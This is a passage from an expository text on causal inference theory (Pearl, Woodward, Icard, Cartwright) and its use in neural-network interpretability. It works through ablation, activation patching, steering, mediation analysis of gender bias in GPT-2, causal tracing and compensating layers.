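Bareinboim and colleagues prove that such gaps are the normal case. If someone draws a structural causal model at random from any smooth distribution, the probability that complete evidence at one level settles every question at a higher level is zero. This doesn't rule out inferring causes from observational data, but the inference also needs assumptions, which the causal graph supplied in the smoking example. Pearl calls a causal quantity identifiable if all models that satisfy the stated assumptions and produce the same data give it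 the same value.

The exceptions include some deterministic models. If X is a fair coin flip and Y always equals X, experiments show that Y always takes the value X is set to. These results also determine the counterfactuals, so if X and Y were both 0, Y would have been 1 had X been 1.

### A neural network as a structural causal model

A small network with one hidden layer consists of two structural equations:

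H = max(0, W₁X + b₁)
Y = W₂H + b₂

X is the list of input numbers, H the list of hidden activations, and Y the output. Training fixed the weights W₁ and W₂ and the constants b₁ and b₂. The input corresponds to the outside variable U, and its distribution depends on which inputs the researcher chooses to study. The hidden activations and the output are inside variables. A deeper network has one more equation for each additional layer.

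These equations contain no hidden noise. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* notes that the input and the intervention fully determine the activations and the output. *The Hydra Effect* applies the same reading to transformers, the kind of network behind most language models. A transformer has separate activations for each position in a text, and activations at one position never affect those at earlier positions. The arrows therefore run only forwards through the layers and the text.

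Because the researcher knows the input, the three-step procedure is simple. Suppose the three-number adder has a hidden unit that computes x + y, another that copies z, and an output that adds their activations. For the input (1, 2, 3), the first unit's activation is 3 and the output is 6. What would the output have been if that activation had been 9?

The abduction step requires no inference, because the outside variables are the known inputs 1, 2 and 3. The action step replaces the first unit's equation with the constant 9. The prediction step runs the rest of the network on the same input, which gives 9 + 3 = 12. In practice, researchers rerun the network and overwrite the unit's activation during the run.

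A researcher can give a network exactly the same input twice, once with the edit and once without, and compare the results. A doctor cannot do this with a patient, because treating a similar patient, or the same patient a year later, changes the outside variables in ways nobody can fully measure. Repeating the comparison for many inputs would distinguish a network like model A from one like model C, because it shows the effect on each input and not just the average. Bareinboim and colleagues point out more generally that anyone who knows a system's equations can compute or simulate the answers to causal questions at every level.

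Some systems involve chance. Many chatbots, for instance, choose each word at random from the probabilities the network produces. The random draws are additional outside variables, and the second run has to reuse them. Otherwise, a change in the text could come from new draws rather than the edit.

Rerunning the network gives an exact answer only if the question specifies which activations to change and what values to give them. The question "What would the adder have returned if it had taken x + y to be 9?" specifies neither. It was easy to answer in the example because one unit held the sum. In a trained network, someone must first propose which activations carry the sum and which of their values stand for 9. If that proposal is wrong, the rerun still gives the correct result for the edit, but it doesn't answer the question about the sum.

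### A program as a causal model

Comparing a network with an algorithm also requires a definition of intervention for the algorithm. The two-step algorithm for the adder is a short program:

s := x + y
output := s + z

The symbol := means that the program computes the right-hand side and stores the result under the name on the left. Icard's *From Programs to Causal Models* (2017) defines an intervention on a program as holding a variable at a chosen value throughout the computation, so that later instructions cannot change it. If we hold s at 9 and run the program on (1, 2, 3), it returns 12, the same answer the network gave when its first activation was 9.

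Both the network and the algorithm now have a definite result for each intervention, so researchers can compare the two directly.

Icard wanted to explain the meaning of "if … had" sentences, and did not write about neural networks. His general definition covers programs that behave differently from structural equations. In one of his examples, two neighbours, Bea and Cam, each want to help Alf when he is in trouble, but not if the other is already helping. Each checks once, decides, and then sets out without checking again. All variables start at 0:

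if Alf is in trouble and Cam is not helping, then Bea intends to help
if Alf is in trouble and Bea is not helping, then Cam intends to help
Bea helps if she intends to
Cam helps if he intends to

If Alf is in trouble (A = 1), both Bea and Cam end up helping (B = 1 and C = 1). But if we also hold B at 1 from the start, Cam sees Bea helping and stays at home. Structural equations cannot give both results, because they satisfy a principle that Pearl calls composition. If setting A to 1 makes B and C equal to 1, then setting both A and B to 1 must also make C equal to 1. The program violates this principle because B changes from 0 to 1 during the run, and holding it at 1 throughout removes the early stage in which it was 0.

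This difference doesn't arise for the adder's algorithm or for an ordinary run of a network, because each variable receives its value once, after all its causes. For an algorithm that repeatedly overwrites a variable, one could treat the value at each step as a separate variable. An intervention would then have to specify the step as well as the value.

Pearl's three steps also work for programs that use random numbers. Icard describes a race in which the tortoise starts at 1 and moves forward by 1 each turn. The hare starts at 0 and usually rests, but with probability 1/4 it jumps between 1 and 7 places. In one race, the hare jumps 1 place, rests, and then jumps 3 places, catching the tortoise at 4. If it had stayed at 0 on the first turn and the later random draws were unchanged, it would have reached only 3 by the third turn. The race would then have gone to a fourth turn, which needs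 a new random draw. To catch the tortoise at 5, the hare would need to jump at least 2 places, which has probability 1/4 × 6/7 = 3/14.

Programs can also handle cases where the number of variables isn't fixed in advance. In Icard's example, an unknown number of students take an exam, and the program creates variables for each student who turns up. An algorithm that processes sentences of any length needs the same flexibility.

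This generality has disadvantages. Icard proves that no procedure can determine, for every program and every pair of variables, whether one directly causes the other. A search through all possible interventions will eventually find an effect if there is one, but it may run forever if there is none. Program variables can also depend on one another in ways that we wouldn't normally call causal. In the exam program, the number of students determines which student variables exist, yet the definition treats this like any other effect. Icard suggests that structural equations may often be more useful for causal explanation in science.

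### Comparing Pearl with Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines

Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines take direct causes and probabilities as basic, while Pearl takes structural equations as basic. Like them, Pearl doesn't try to reduce causation to something non-causal, as Bareinboim and colleagues note. These equations already specify which variables cause which.

The assumptions behind the two approaches also correspond closely. Wang and colleagues compare structural equations with causal graphs and match the autonomy of equations to modularity, the assumption that an intervention removes the arrows into a variable and leaves the other relations unchanged. They also match the independence of the outside variables to causal sufficiency. These last two assumptions both rule out unmeasured common causes.

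Spirtes and colleagues mainly wanted to find an unknown causal graph from data, so they needed the Faithfulness condition and search algorithms, though their manipulation theorem also predicts the effects of interventions from a known graph. Pearl's central question is identification, or whether the available data determine the effect of an intervention, given a graph that the researcher is prepared to defend.

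Pearl mainly adds a way to express and compute counterfactuals for individual cases. The manipulation theorem gives the same predictions for model A as for model C, and only the equations distinguish them. But in medicine this extra detail requires assumptions that researchers often can't test, as Wang and colleagues stress. Some statisticians avoid counterfactuals for this reason. Philip Dawid, for example, developed a theory of causation based only on decisions and observable consequences.

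Pearl presents structural causal models as a general theory and the other approaches as restricted versions of it. Wang and colleagues regard the approaches as complementary and warn that the assumptions behind structural equations can be too restrictive. Their caution seems justified for patients, because nobody knows the structural equations that describe them.

It is much weaker for the activations of a neural network, because the code and weights supply the equations and researchers can check any counterfactual by running the network again. The equations of an algorithm proposed to explain the network are still a hypothesis.

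## What counts as an intervention, and whether editing a network qualifies

In Pearl's framework, an intervention is an operation on equations. To test the equations, a researcher has to change the real system, and most ways of changing one variable also change others. James Woodward's *Making Things Happen* (2003) sets out the conditions a change must meet to show that one variable causes another.

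### Woodward's four conditions

Let X be the reading of a barometer, Y the occurrence of a storm, and Z the air pressure, which influences both. Let I be whatever changes the reading. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*, I is an intervention on X with respect to Y if it meets four conditions:

1. I is the only cause of X. A person who clamps the needle in place meets this condition. A person who leans on it, so that it still moves a little with the air pressure, does not.
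2. I does not cause Y by a route that avoids X. A clamp that also released chemicals into the clouds would fail.
3. Nothing that causes I also affects Y by a route that avoids X. This condition fails if the person checks the air pressure first and clamps the needle low on low-pressure days.
4. I leaves Y's other causes at the values they had, apart from any that lie on the path from I through X to Y. This condition fails if the air pressure happens to drop whenever someone clamps the needle.

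Suppose the pressure is low on 20 of 100 days, and storms follow on 15 of those days and on 4 of the other 80. A barometer's needle is low exactly when the pressure is, so an observer sees storms on 75% of days with a low reading and 5% of the rest. If someone instead flips a coin each day to decide whether to clamp the needle low or high, storms will follow on about 19% of days in either position, so the reading does not cause storms. Clamping the needle to match the pressure would give 75% and 5% again, which would not show whether the reading causes storms.

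On Woodward's account, X has an overall effect on Y if at least one intervention that meets these conditions would change Y or its probability. The conditions are relative to a particular effect. For example, patients may recover faster because they expect a pill to help, even if the drug in it does nothing. Handing out the pill is then not an intervention on drug intake with respect to recovery, because the pill also affects recovery through expectation. It may still be an intervention on drug intake with respect to the level of the drug in the blood.

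### Why free action is not enough

Woodward's conditions don't mention people, whereas earlier theories of this kind put human action at the centre. In 1971 the Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright explained causes in terms of what people can bring about by acting. Peter Menzies and Huw Price developed the approach in 1993, proposing that A causes B if bringing about A would be an effective way for a free agent to bring about B. They hoped to define causation without using any causal notion. They argued that everyone has direct experience, from an early age, of doing one thing and thereby achieving another, so nobody needs a concept of cause to understand what action is.

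A free act does not always separate real causes from spurious ones. If someone freely sets a barometer's needle to match the air pressure, the needle's position will still correlate with storms without causing them. Similarly, a patient who freely takes a drug may recover because of the placebo effect, even if the drug itself does nothing. We could also require that the act be independent of the weather and affect recovery only through the drug, but then the act's causal history would separate real from spurious causes, and whether it was free would not matter.

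Agency theories also have trouble with causes that nobody can control. Menzies and Price discuss the claim that friction between continental plates caused the 1989 San Francisco earthquake. They reply that the plates resemble models that seismologists can manipulate. But a small model may leave out processes that matter at full size. A model resembles the plates in the relevant way only if the same causal processes operate in both, so the reply relies on the notion of causation that the theory was meant to explain.

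Woodward handles such cases differently. The Moon's gravity causes the tides, although nobody can change it. Perhaps no physical process could change the Moon's pull without affecting the tides in some other way, because any massive body that shifted the Moon might also pull on the oceans. For Woodward it is enough that Newton's theory determines what the tides would do if the Moon's pull alone were different.

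### The charge of circularity

The conditions use the word "cause" throughout. If interventions explain causes and causes explain interventions, the account seems to go in a circle.

Woodward accepts that his account does not reduce causation to anything non-causal, but denies that it is viciously circular. To decide whether I is an intervention on X with respect to Y, we need to know what controls X and whether I can affect Y by a route that bypasses X, but not whether X causes Y. In the barometer case, we must already know that the coin determines the clamp's position and cannot affect the weather except through the needle. From this and the record of storms, we can learn whether the needle's position affects the weather.

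The account also has enough content to conflict with rival theories. It implies that a gardener who fails to water a plant causes its death, since watering would have kept it alive. The failure is not a cause under theories that require a cause to transfer energy or momentum to its effect.

In *Taking Control*, Henning Strandin (2020) argues that the circle is vicious after all and that Woodward's theory cannot tell us what causation is. For example, in the barometer case, "the coin determines the clamp's position" is also a causal claim, so by Woodward's account it is about interventions on the coin, which have causes of their own, and so on. But Strandin keeps part of the theory, a sufficient condition for causation that supports sound inferences from experiments. Researchers studying neural networks need only this part, because they are trying to find out which activations affect the output,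 not what causation is.

### A proof that natural requirements lead back to the circle

A related circularity affects the mathematical models themselves. In *What is causal about causal models and representations?*, Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025) study causal Bayesian networks, which are causal graphs combined with probabilities, like the one for smoking, yellow fingers and cancer. Such a network predicts the result of each intervention in the model, but it doesn't specify which actions in the world count as that intervention.

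They introduce the problem with a dialogue. Omar has measured two correlated quantities, A and B. Sofia believes that A causes B, so she predicts that setting B to 5 will not change A's distribution. Omar does something that makes B always 5 and A always 1. Sofia objects that he has intervened on A as well. He tries again, and this time B is 5 and A has its usual distribution, which Sofia takes as proof that she was right. But she would accept an action as an intervention on B only if it left A alone, so her prediction could not fail, even if B caused A.

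The same thing happens with larger models under the rule that most people would find natural. On this rule, an action counts as a given intervention if the variables it should change get the intended probabilities given their direct causes, all other variables keep their old probabilities given theirs, and no dependence appears that the graph rules out. Multiplying these probabilities together gives exactly the distribution that the model predicts, so an action counts as the intervention only when the prediction is correct. No experiment can therefore refute a model that fits the ordinary data.

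Could a better rule avoid this? Jørgensen and colleagues list some requirements that a rule should meet:

- If an action has exactly the result that the model predicts for an intervention, it counts as that intervention.
- No action counts as two interventions with different predicted results.
- Whether an action counts as an intervention doesn't depend on which other interventions the researcher has listed.
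- An action that creates dependences the graph rules out doesn't count as any intervention.

They prove that only the circular rule meets all four. Suppose a rule counts some action as the intervention d. The result of the action must fit the graph, or it would not count as anything. There is then some intervention b, perhaps one that changes every variable at once, whose predicted result is exactly what happened. If the researcher adds b to the list, the action counts as b because it has b's result. It also still counts as d, because additions to the list make no difference. Since an action cannot count as two interventions with different predictions, d must predict what happened too. (They also discuss a fifth requirement, that an intervention gives the variables it sets the intended probabilities, but this follows from the other four.)

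The proof shows that a testable reading of causal models has to give up at least one requirement, but it leaves open which. It doesn't show that causal models are untestable. In one of their examples, each unit of LDL cholesterol raises the severity of heart disease by 2, each unit of HDL cholesterol lowers it by 1, and the two vary independently and by the same amount. People with one extra unit of total cholesterol then have, on average, half a unit more of each kind, so their severity is 2 × 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.5 higher. A model with an arrow from total cholesterol to heart disease predicts that raising the total by 1 will raise severity by 0.5.

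If somebody raises LDL alone by 1, disease severity rises by 2. Under the circular rule, this result can't refute the model, because the relation between cholesterol and disease has changed and the action therefore counts as an intervention on both. The result can refute the model under a rule that accepts any action with the intended effect on total cholesterol. But that rule allows one action to count as two different interventions, so it can also reject a correct model. If somebody sets two variables at once, the action also counts as an intervention on just one of them, and the model's prediction for that single-variable intervention will usually be wrong.

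Another option is to count only the simplest action that has the intended effect, but whether the model is correct then depends on what "simple" means. In their example, a figure moves to one of six positions. Two of the three positions on the left earn 1 point and the third loses 1 point, so a model fitted to random moves predicts that going left earns a point with probability 2/3. The model is correct if the simplest way to go left is to choose a left-hand position at random, but wrong if it is to take the shortest walk, which always ends at the position that loses a point.

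The requirement that an action with the right result always counts as an intervention seems the easiest to give up when we know how the action works. We can tell painted fingers from stained ones without looking at cancer rates. Jørgensen and colleagues use a similar reason to exempt neural networks from a regress. For most systems, they argue, anyone who explains interventions on a high-level model through interventions on a lower-level one needs a still lower level to explain those, without end. In a neural network, the regress stops at the activations, because programmers build the network as a causal model and there is no doubt about its wiring or about what it means to set an activation. The cholesterol problem can still return one level up, because several different edits may seem to set a quantity such as x + y.

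### Changing one rule at a time

Pearl and Woodward both rely on modularity, the assumption that one can change the rule for one variable while the rules for the others stay the same. Modularity helps to choose between equations that fit the same data. Take these two rules, in which U and V stand for outside influences:

Y = 2X + U
Z = 3X + 4Y + V

Suppose the real mechanisms are Y = 2X + U and Z = 3X + 4Y + V. Replacing Y in the second rule with 2X + U gives Z = 11X + 4U + V, and the rewritten pair agrees with the original on every observation. If someone changes the first rule to Y = 5X + U, the original second rule stays the same, but the rewritten one becomes Z = 23X + 4U + V, so the rewritten pair is not modular.

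The philosopher Nancy Cartwright rejects modularity as a general requirement in *Modularity: It Can—and Generally Does—Fail* (2001), because one physical part may be responsible for several causal relations. For example, the width of a single pipe in a machine might determine how strongly a pump affects both water flow and noise. Replacing the pipe would change both relations, yet the pump is surely a cause of each effect.

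An interventionist can reply that the failure is a reason to look for better variables. If we treat the width of the pipe as a variable, the rules for flow and noise no longer have to change when the width does. Woodward's treatment of the Moon suggests another reply, that we only need a definite answer about what would happen if one relation changed alone, even if nobody can change it. Neither reply guarantees that suitable variables or a suitable theory will always exist, so Cartwright's objection still limits how widely we can assume modularity.

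She has also complained that interventionism confuses causation with one way of testing for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that observational data can support causal claims too, but that those claims are still about what would happen under an intervention.

Modularity holds by construction for the activations of a neural network, because the code computes each one with its own instruction. But changing a single weight can change the rules for many activations at once, since many image networks use the same weights at every location in the picture.

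Modular activations also don't guarantee that the variables of a proposed algorithm are modular. Suppose the three-number adder has a unit that stores 10 × (x + y) + z, and later layers extract x + y and z from it and add them. On the input (1, 2, 3), the unit holds 33 and the output is 6. To find out what the network would do if x + y were 9, a researcher might copy in the unit's activation from the input (4, 5, 8), which is 98. The output becomes 17 instead of 9 + 3 = 12, because the unit also stores z, so copying its activation changes z from 3 to 8.

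### Constants, new rules and edited rules

Geiger and colleagues distinguish three ways of changing a variable's rule. A hard intervention replaces it with a constant. A soft intervention replaces it with any other rule. An "interventional" replaces it with a new rule that can depend on the old one.

In one of their examples, X is a digit and Y is true if X is greater than 5. Setting Y to true is a hard intervention. Replacing the rule with "Y is true if X is at most 5" is a soft one. An interventional that negates the current rule's output gives the same result as the soft intervention when applied once, but applying it again restores the original rule, whereas repeating the soft intervention changes nothing.

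Another of their interventionals fixes a single digit of a number. Let f be the value that the old rule produces, and let p be the position of the digit, counted from 0 on the right. To set that digit to q, one uses:

new value = f − (old digit in position p) × 10ᵖ + q × 10ᵖ

Setting the tens digit to 9 turns 472 into 472 − 70 + 90 = 492. On an input where the old rule gives 385, it gives 395. A hard intervention could not do this, because it would replace the whole number with a constant and so overwrite the other digits too. In the adder, setting the tens digit of 33 to 9 gives 93, and the adder correctly outputs 12.

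Most interventionals don't behave like setting a variable. Geiger and colleagues identify two properties of hard interventions. The order of interventions on different variables doesn't matter, and the last intervention on a variable cancels earlier ones on it. Fixing digits has both properties. Setting the tens digit to 9 and the units digit to 0 turns 472 into 490 in either order, and setting the tens digit to 9 and then to 3 has the same effect as setting it to 3. Geiger and colleagues prove that interventionals with this structure are equivalent to hard interventions on a new set of variables, here the digits. This result lets researchers treat a quantity as a variable even if it shares its network units with other quantities.

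The common ways of editing a network fit into this scheme. Suppose a unit's activation is 1, 2 and 9 on three inputs, and the network is running on the third:

| Edit | What it does | New activation | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | Sets the activation to zero | 0 | Hard |
| Mean ablation | Sets it to its average over a set of inputs | 4 | Hard |
| Resampled ablation | Sets it to its value on another input, chosen at random | 1 or 2 | Hard, with a random constant |
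| Activation patching | Sets it to its value on another input, chosen on purpose | 2, if the second input is chosen | Hard |
| Steering | Adds a fixed amount | 14, if the amount is 5 | Interventional |

Steering lacks one of the two properties, because adding 5 twice adds 10, not 5. It resembles what Frederick Eberhardt and Richard Scheines call a soft intervention, which adds an outside influence on a variable without cutting off its usual causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an experiment in which people receive random amounts of money on top of their normal income. Geiger and colleagues use the term "soft intervention" in a different sense.

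### Network edits under Woodward's conditions

Let I be the instruction that overwrites a unit's activation, X the activation, and Y the network's output. In ablation and patching, I is the only cause of X because it replaces the value the network would have computed. I affects Y only through X, since the instruction writes to that unit alone. Earlier units and other units in the same layer keep their values, and later units change only because X does.

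The remaining condition rules out a common cause of the edit and the output. Zero and mean ablation meet it, since the new value doesn't depend on the current input. In patching, researchers often choose a second input that resembles the current one, so the new value is related to the current input. This isn't a problem if they compare edited and unedited runs on the same input, because the input then can't explain the difference in output.

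Steering does not meet the condition that I is the only cause of X, because the new activation still includes the old one. Comparing runs with and without steering on the same input still isolates the effect of the added amount.

Few experiments outside computing come as close to Woodward's ideal as editing a network does, but whether an edit counts as an intervention depends on the variable in question. Replacing 33 with 98 in the adder is a perfect intervention on the unit, but it is not an intervention on x + y with respect to the output, because it also affects the output through z.

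### States that no input produces

Woodward's four conditions don't require the new value to be one that X normally takes, so an edit can meet all of them and still put the network in a state that never occurs in ordinary use.

Consider an invented network with inputs x and y, which may be negative, and these equations:

H₁ = max(0, x)
H₂ = max(0, y)
H₃ = max(0, x + y)
D = max(0, H₃ − H₁ − H₂)
output = H₂ + 10D

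H₃ is never greater than H₁ + H₂, so for every input D is 0 and the output equals H₂. On the input (1, 2), the first three units hold 1, 2 and 3, and the output is 2. Zero ablation of H₁ changes their activations to 0, 2 and 3, a combination no input can produce. D becomes 1 and the output rises to 12.

The output equals H₂ on all of the network's inputs, so an explanation of how the network handles them can leave out H₁, H₃ and D. A researcher might still conclude that H₁ normally lowers the output by 10. That is correct as a claim about this intervention, because H₁ keeps D switched off.

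Copying in an activation from a real input doesn't solve the problem. On the input (4, 0), H₁ is 4. Patching this value into the run on (1, 2) gives the activations 4, 2 and 3. Each can occur separately, but no input produces all three together. The straight-line distance from this state to the nearest one that some input can produce is about 1.73, compared with 0.58 after zero ablation. Yet D stays at 0 and the output stays at 2, so distance alone is a poor guide to whether an edit will give a misleading result.

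Patching all three units at once from (4, 0) would give a possible state, but the output would be the same as for (4, 0), so we would learn nothing about H₁ in particular.

In *The Tangled Web They Weave*, Bleher (2026) proposes a way to switch units off without leaving the set of possible states. The method changes the input in small steps until the chosen units reach zero. Each step is the smallest change that lowers those units at the desired rate. The network computes all activations as usual, and none are overwritten. To switch off H₁ on the input (1, 2), the method lowers x to 0. The first three units then hold 0, 2 and 2, D stays at 0, and the output is still 2.

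This avoids the false alarm from D, but H₃ has fallen from 3 to 2, although H₁ has no connection to it. The change in x reached H₃ without passing through H₁, so the procedure is not an intervention on H₁ with respect to H₃. Bleher acknowledges that the method doesn't hold other activations fixed, but describes it as an application of Pearl's three steps for counterfactuals. Pearl's action step keeps the input and replaces an equation, whereas this method finds an input that would have made the unit zero. Philosophers call such reasoning from effect back to cause "backtracking", and Pearl's and Woodward's accounts both exclude it.

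The measurements reflect this difference. Bleher tested small networks that sort points in a plane into four quadrants, and recorded a link from one unit to another if switching off the first changed the second enough. In a network built by hand, four units in the first layer detect whether each coordinate is positive or negative. The first links to appear as the activations fell ran in both directions between a quadrant's unit and its two detectors, although a later unit cannot affect an earlier one. Only 40% of the links in this network ran from a unit to one it feeds directly. In a second hand-built network, whose first layer mixes the two coordinates, the share was between 33% and 50%.

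The direct links agreed well with existing methods that score connections by patching or by estimating the effect of patching. In 26 of 32 comparisons, the existing method kept all the direct links. The other links are better read as showing which units change together when the input changes. A large pattern of links does not show that a network has learned something. For one of the two network designs, five of twelve patterns from untrained networks were larger than the trained network's pattern for the same quadrant.

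Overwriting an activation is still the better test of whether one unit affects another. The danger in the invented network came from D, a unit that is inactive on every input and became active only after the edit. Researchers can look for such units by comparing the activations in an edited run with those on a large set of ordinary inputs, although a unit that is inactive on all of those inputs may still be active on others.

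## Measuring how much of an effect passes through one component

Overwriting a unit's activation shows whether that unit affects a network's output. Researchers often also want to know how much of an input's effect passes through the unit. In medicine, for example, suppose a drug causes headaches, patients treat them with aspirin, and aspirin also influences the disease. The drug then affects recovery both directly and through aspirin. Aspirin is a mediator, a variable through which part of a cause's effect passes.

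### Pearl's definitions

Pearl's *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001) uses counterfactuals to separate the two routes. Let X be the treatment, M the mediator and Y the outcome. M(x) is the value M would take if X were x, and Y(x, m) is the value Y would take if X were x and M were m. For a change of X from 0 to 1 in a single case:

Total effect = Y(1, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0))
Natural direct effect = Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(0))
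Natural indirect effect = Y(0, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0))

The natural direct effect compares a patient's outcome without the drug to her outcome if she got the drug but took only as much aspirin as she would have without it. The natural indirect effect compares her outcome without the drug to her outcome if she still got no drug but took as much aspirin as the drug would have led her to take. For a population, each effect is averaged over its members.

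Pearl contrasts the natural direct effect with the controlled direct effect, which holds aspirin at one chosen level for everyone. Suppose a patient takes aspirin only when treated, and the drug works for her only in combination with aspirin. Her natural direct effect is zero, because it holds her aspirin intake at its untreated level, which is zero. If we fix her intake at one tablet, the drug works, so the controlled direct effect isn't zero. There is no controlled indirect effect, since holding variables fixed cannot block the direct arrow from drug to recovery.

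Natural effects are hard to measure in people. Measuring Y(1, M(0)) requires giving a patient the drug together with the amount of aspirin she would have taken without the drug. To learn that amount, we would have to test the same patient under both conditions. Pearl proves that a researcher can still estimate the average from experiments if, given some background variables, the aspirin a patient would take without the drug is independent of how she would respond to each combination of drug and aspirin.

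Researchers don't need this assumption for a neural network, because they can run the network with X = 0, store the activation M, run it again with X = 1, and overwrite M with the stored value.

### Why the parts may not add up to the total

Suppose M = X and Y = X + M + XM. The four possible combinations are:

| X | M | Y |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 |

When X goes from 0 to 1, the total effect is 3. The natural direct and indirect effects are each 1. The remaining 1 comes from the product XM, which contributes only if X and M both change.

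Pearl shows that the total effect always equals the indirect effect minus the direct effect of the reverse change. Here, changing X from 1 to 0 while M stays at 1 lowers Y from 3 to 1, a direct effect of −2. The indirect effect is 1, so the total effect is 1 − (−2) = 3. In a linear model, reversing the change only flips the sign of the direct effect, so the direct and indirect effects add up to the total.

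Some authors choose definitions that make the direct and indirect effects always add up to the total effect. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) defines the natural indirect effect as Y(1, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0)), which is 2 in the example. *Decomposition of Total Effect with the Notion of Natural Counterfactual Interaction Effect* (2020) also gives the opposite split, with a direct effect of 2 and an indirect effect of 1. M therefore carries two thirds of the total effect under the first definition and one third under the second.

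Each answer corresponds to an experiment on a network. Inserting M = 1 into the run with X = 0 raises Y by 1, while inserting M = 0 into the run with X = 1 lowers Y by 2. A percentage for "how much passes through M" means little unless we know which run the researcher edited.

The result also depends on the population. *Backtracking Direct, Indirect and Total Effects* (2026) discusses Pearl's effects alongside "population intervention" effects, which compare the actual population with one in which nobody is exposed. In the earlier example of smoking and yellow fingers, the cancer risk is 0.10 if everyone smokes and 0.01 if nobody does, a total effect of 0.09. But because 70% of people don't smoke, ending smoking would lower the population's average risk by only 0.027. Likewise, an effect averaged over prompts depends on which prompts the researcher picks.

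### Gender bias in GPT-2

*Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) was the first large application of these definitions to language models, mainly GPT-2, an early family of models from OpenAI. In the paper's running example, the model continues the prompt "The nurse said that" with "he" 3.1% of the time and "she" 22.4% of the time, a he-to-she ratio of 0.14. If "man" replaces "nurse", the probabilities become 31.5% and 2.4%, a ratio of 13.1. The total effect is the proportional change in this ratio, 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 92.6.

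They combined 17 sentence templates with 169 professions to make 2,873 prompts. For professions that people associate with men, they replaced the profession with "woman" and inverted the ratio. The average total effect was 112.3 in the small version of GPT-2 and 225.2 in the largest. With random weights it was 0.12, so training had produced the bias.

The mediators were individual neurons at the position of the profession word. To measure a neuron's indirect effect, Vig and colleagues kept "nurse" in the prompt and set the neuron to the value it had for "man". To measure the direct effect, they changed the prompt to "man" and held the neuron at its value for "nurse". In the small model, changing about 4% of the neurons was enough to match the effect of changing all of them, and more than half of these were in the first two layers.

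They also studied attention heads, the components that carry information from one word's position to another's. Here the prompts were longer, such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", with "was caring" and "was screaming" as the possible continuations. The intervention changed "she" to "he". Changing ten of the small model's 144 heads matched the effect of changing all of them.

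The heads acted almost independently. The sum of their separate effects differed from their joint effect by 0.7% to 11.3%, depending on the model. For neurons in the small model, the separate effects summed to 4.0, while changing all the neurons together had an effect of 112.3. Vig and colleagues concluded that neurons amplify one another's effects.

That comparison needs care because ratios multiply. If ten neurons each double the ratio of "he" to "she", each has an effect of 1 and the sum is 10. Together they multiply the ratio by 1,024, an effect of 1,023, even if no neuron changes what another does. Vig and colleagues report that their results were robust to the choice of measure, but the gap between 4.0 and 112.3 is not by itself evidence of interaction.

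### Patching, tracing and paths

Vig and colleagues measure indirect effects by activation patching. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, gives the example of copying a component's activation from a run on "The managers" into a run on "The manager", then measuring how far the model's preference moves from "is" towards "are".

Causal tracing, which Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022, uses a damaged prompt instead of a second one. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, give the example "The Space Needle is in the city of". The model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. Adding random noise to the numbers that stand for "The Space Needle" lowers this to 0.001. The researcher then reruns the noisy prompt, restores one activation from the clean run, and calculates:

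tracing effect = P(Seattle | noisy prompt, restored activation) − P(Seattle | noisy prompt)

If restoring an activation raised the probability to 0.462, it would recover half of what the noise removed. This increase is the natural indirect effect of removing the noise, where X = 0 is the noisy prompt and X = 1 is the clean one. Researchers usually restore five or ten neighbouring layers together, so a large effect is the effect of the group, not of any one layer.

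Path patching divides the effect further. Suppose that Z = X, W = Z + X and Y = 2Z + 3W. When X goes from 0 to 1, Y rises from 0 to 8. Patching Z = 1 into the run with X = 0 makes W equal to 1 and Y equal to 5, but this increase of 5 combines the effects of two routes, Z → Y and Z → W → Y.

To isolate the effect along the longer route, the researcher gives W the new value of Z while Y still receives the old one. W is then 1 and Y is 2 × 0 + 3 × 1 = 3. If only Y receives the new value of Z, the result is 2, the effect along the shorter route. Both interventions change what one component receives from another without changing the sending component itself. Pearl defined such path-specific effects in 2001 and noted that they cannot always be estimated from data, even with a causal graph that has no unmeasured common causes. In a neural network, researchers can compute them by running the network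 with the altered connections.

### When later layers compensate

*The Hydra Effect* shows how an ablation can understate a component's role. It tested a 7-billion-parameter language model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family on 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". The model's attention layers alternate with feed-forward layers, which process each position separately. Every layer adds its output to a running total, from which the model computes a score for each possible next word.

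Because the layers' outputs are added together, the researchers could calculate how much each layer contributed to the top word's score with all other layers held fixed, which approximates the layer's direct effect. To measure its total effect, they replaced the layer's output with its output on other prompts and let the later layers' outputs change accordingly.

For most layers and prompts, the replacement lowered the top word's score by less than the layer's direct contribution, even though later layers also lost the information it supplied. In one example, replacing the output of attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more. Some later feed-forward layers normally lower the top word's score, and they lowered it less after the replacement.

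In the middle layers, these responses restored about 70% of the lost score. If a layer directly contributes 10 points, ablating it might therefore lower the score by only 3. The direct effects and the compensation were most closely related at layer 23 of 32, where a linear fit between them explained 92% of the variance. Almost all of the compensation there came from the feed-forward layers.

A small model from the paper shows how complete compensation would work. The output is y = x + f, where x normally equals the input u. The backup f is 0 when x equals u, and equals u otherwise. For u = 5, the output is normally 5 + 0 = 5. Setting x to 0 switches on the backup, so the output is 0 + 5 = 5. The total effect of the ablation is zero because its direct effect of −5 and its indirect effect of +5, through f, cancel, as effects do in networks that violate the Faithfulness condition.

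Researchers who had seen similar backups in GPT-2 suspected that they were caused by dropout, a training technique that randomly switches units off. Dropout can't explain the backups in the Chinchilla model, which was trained without it. The paper conjectures that ordinary training may sometimes break components and so favour networks with backups.

The experiments covered one model and only whole layers, but they show that a weak ablation effect does not mean a component is unimportant. Direct effects are not a reliable measure of importance either, because later layers may erase much of what a layer contributes.

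### Causes that single ablations miss

Mueller distinguishes two kinds of redundancy, using an example from the philosopher Ned Hall. Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle. In preemption, Suzy's rock breaks the bottle first, but Billy's would have broken it otherwise. Backup layers fit this pattern. In overdetermination, both rocks hit at the same time, and either would have been enough to break the bottle.

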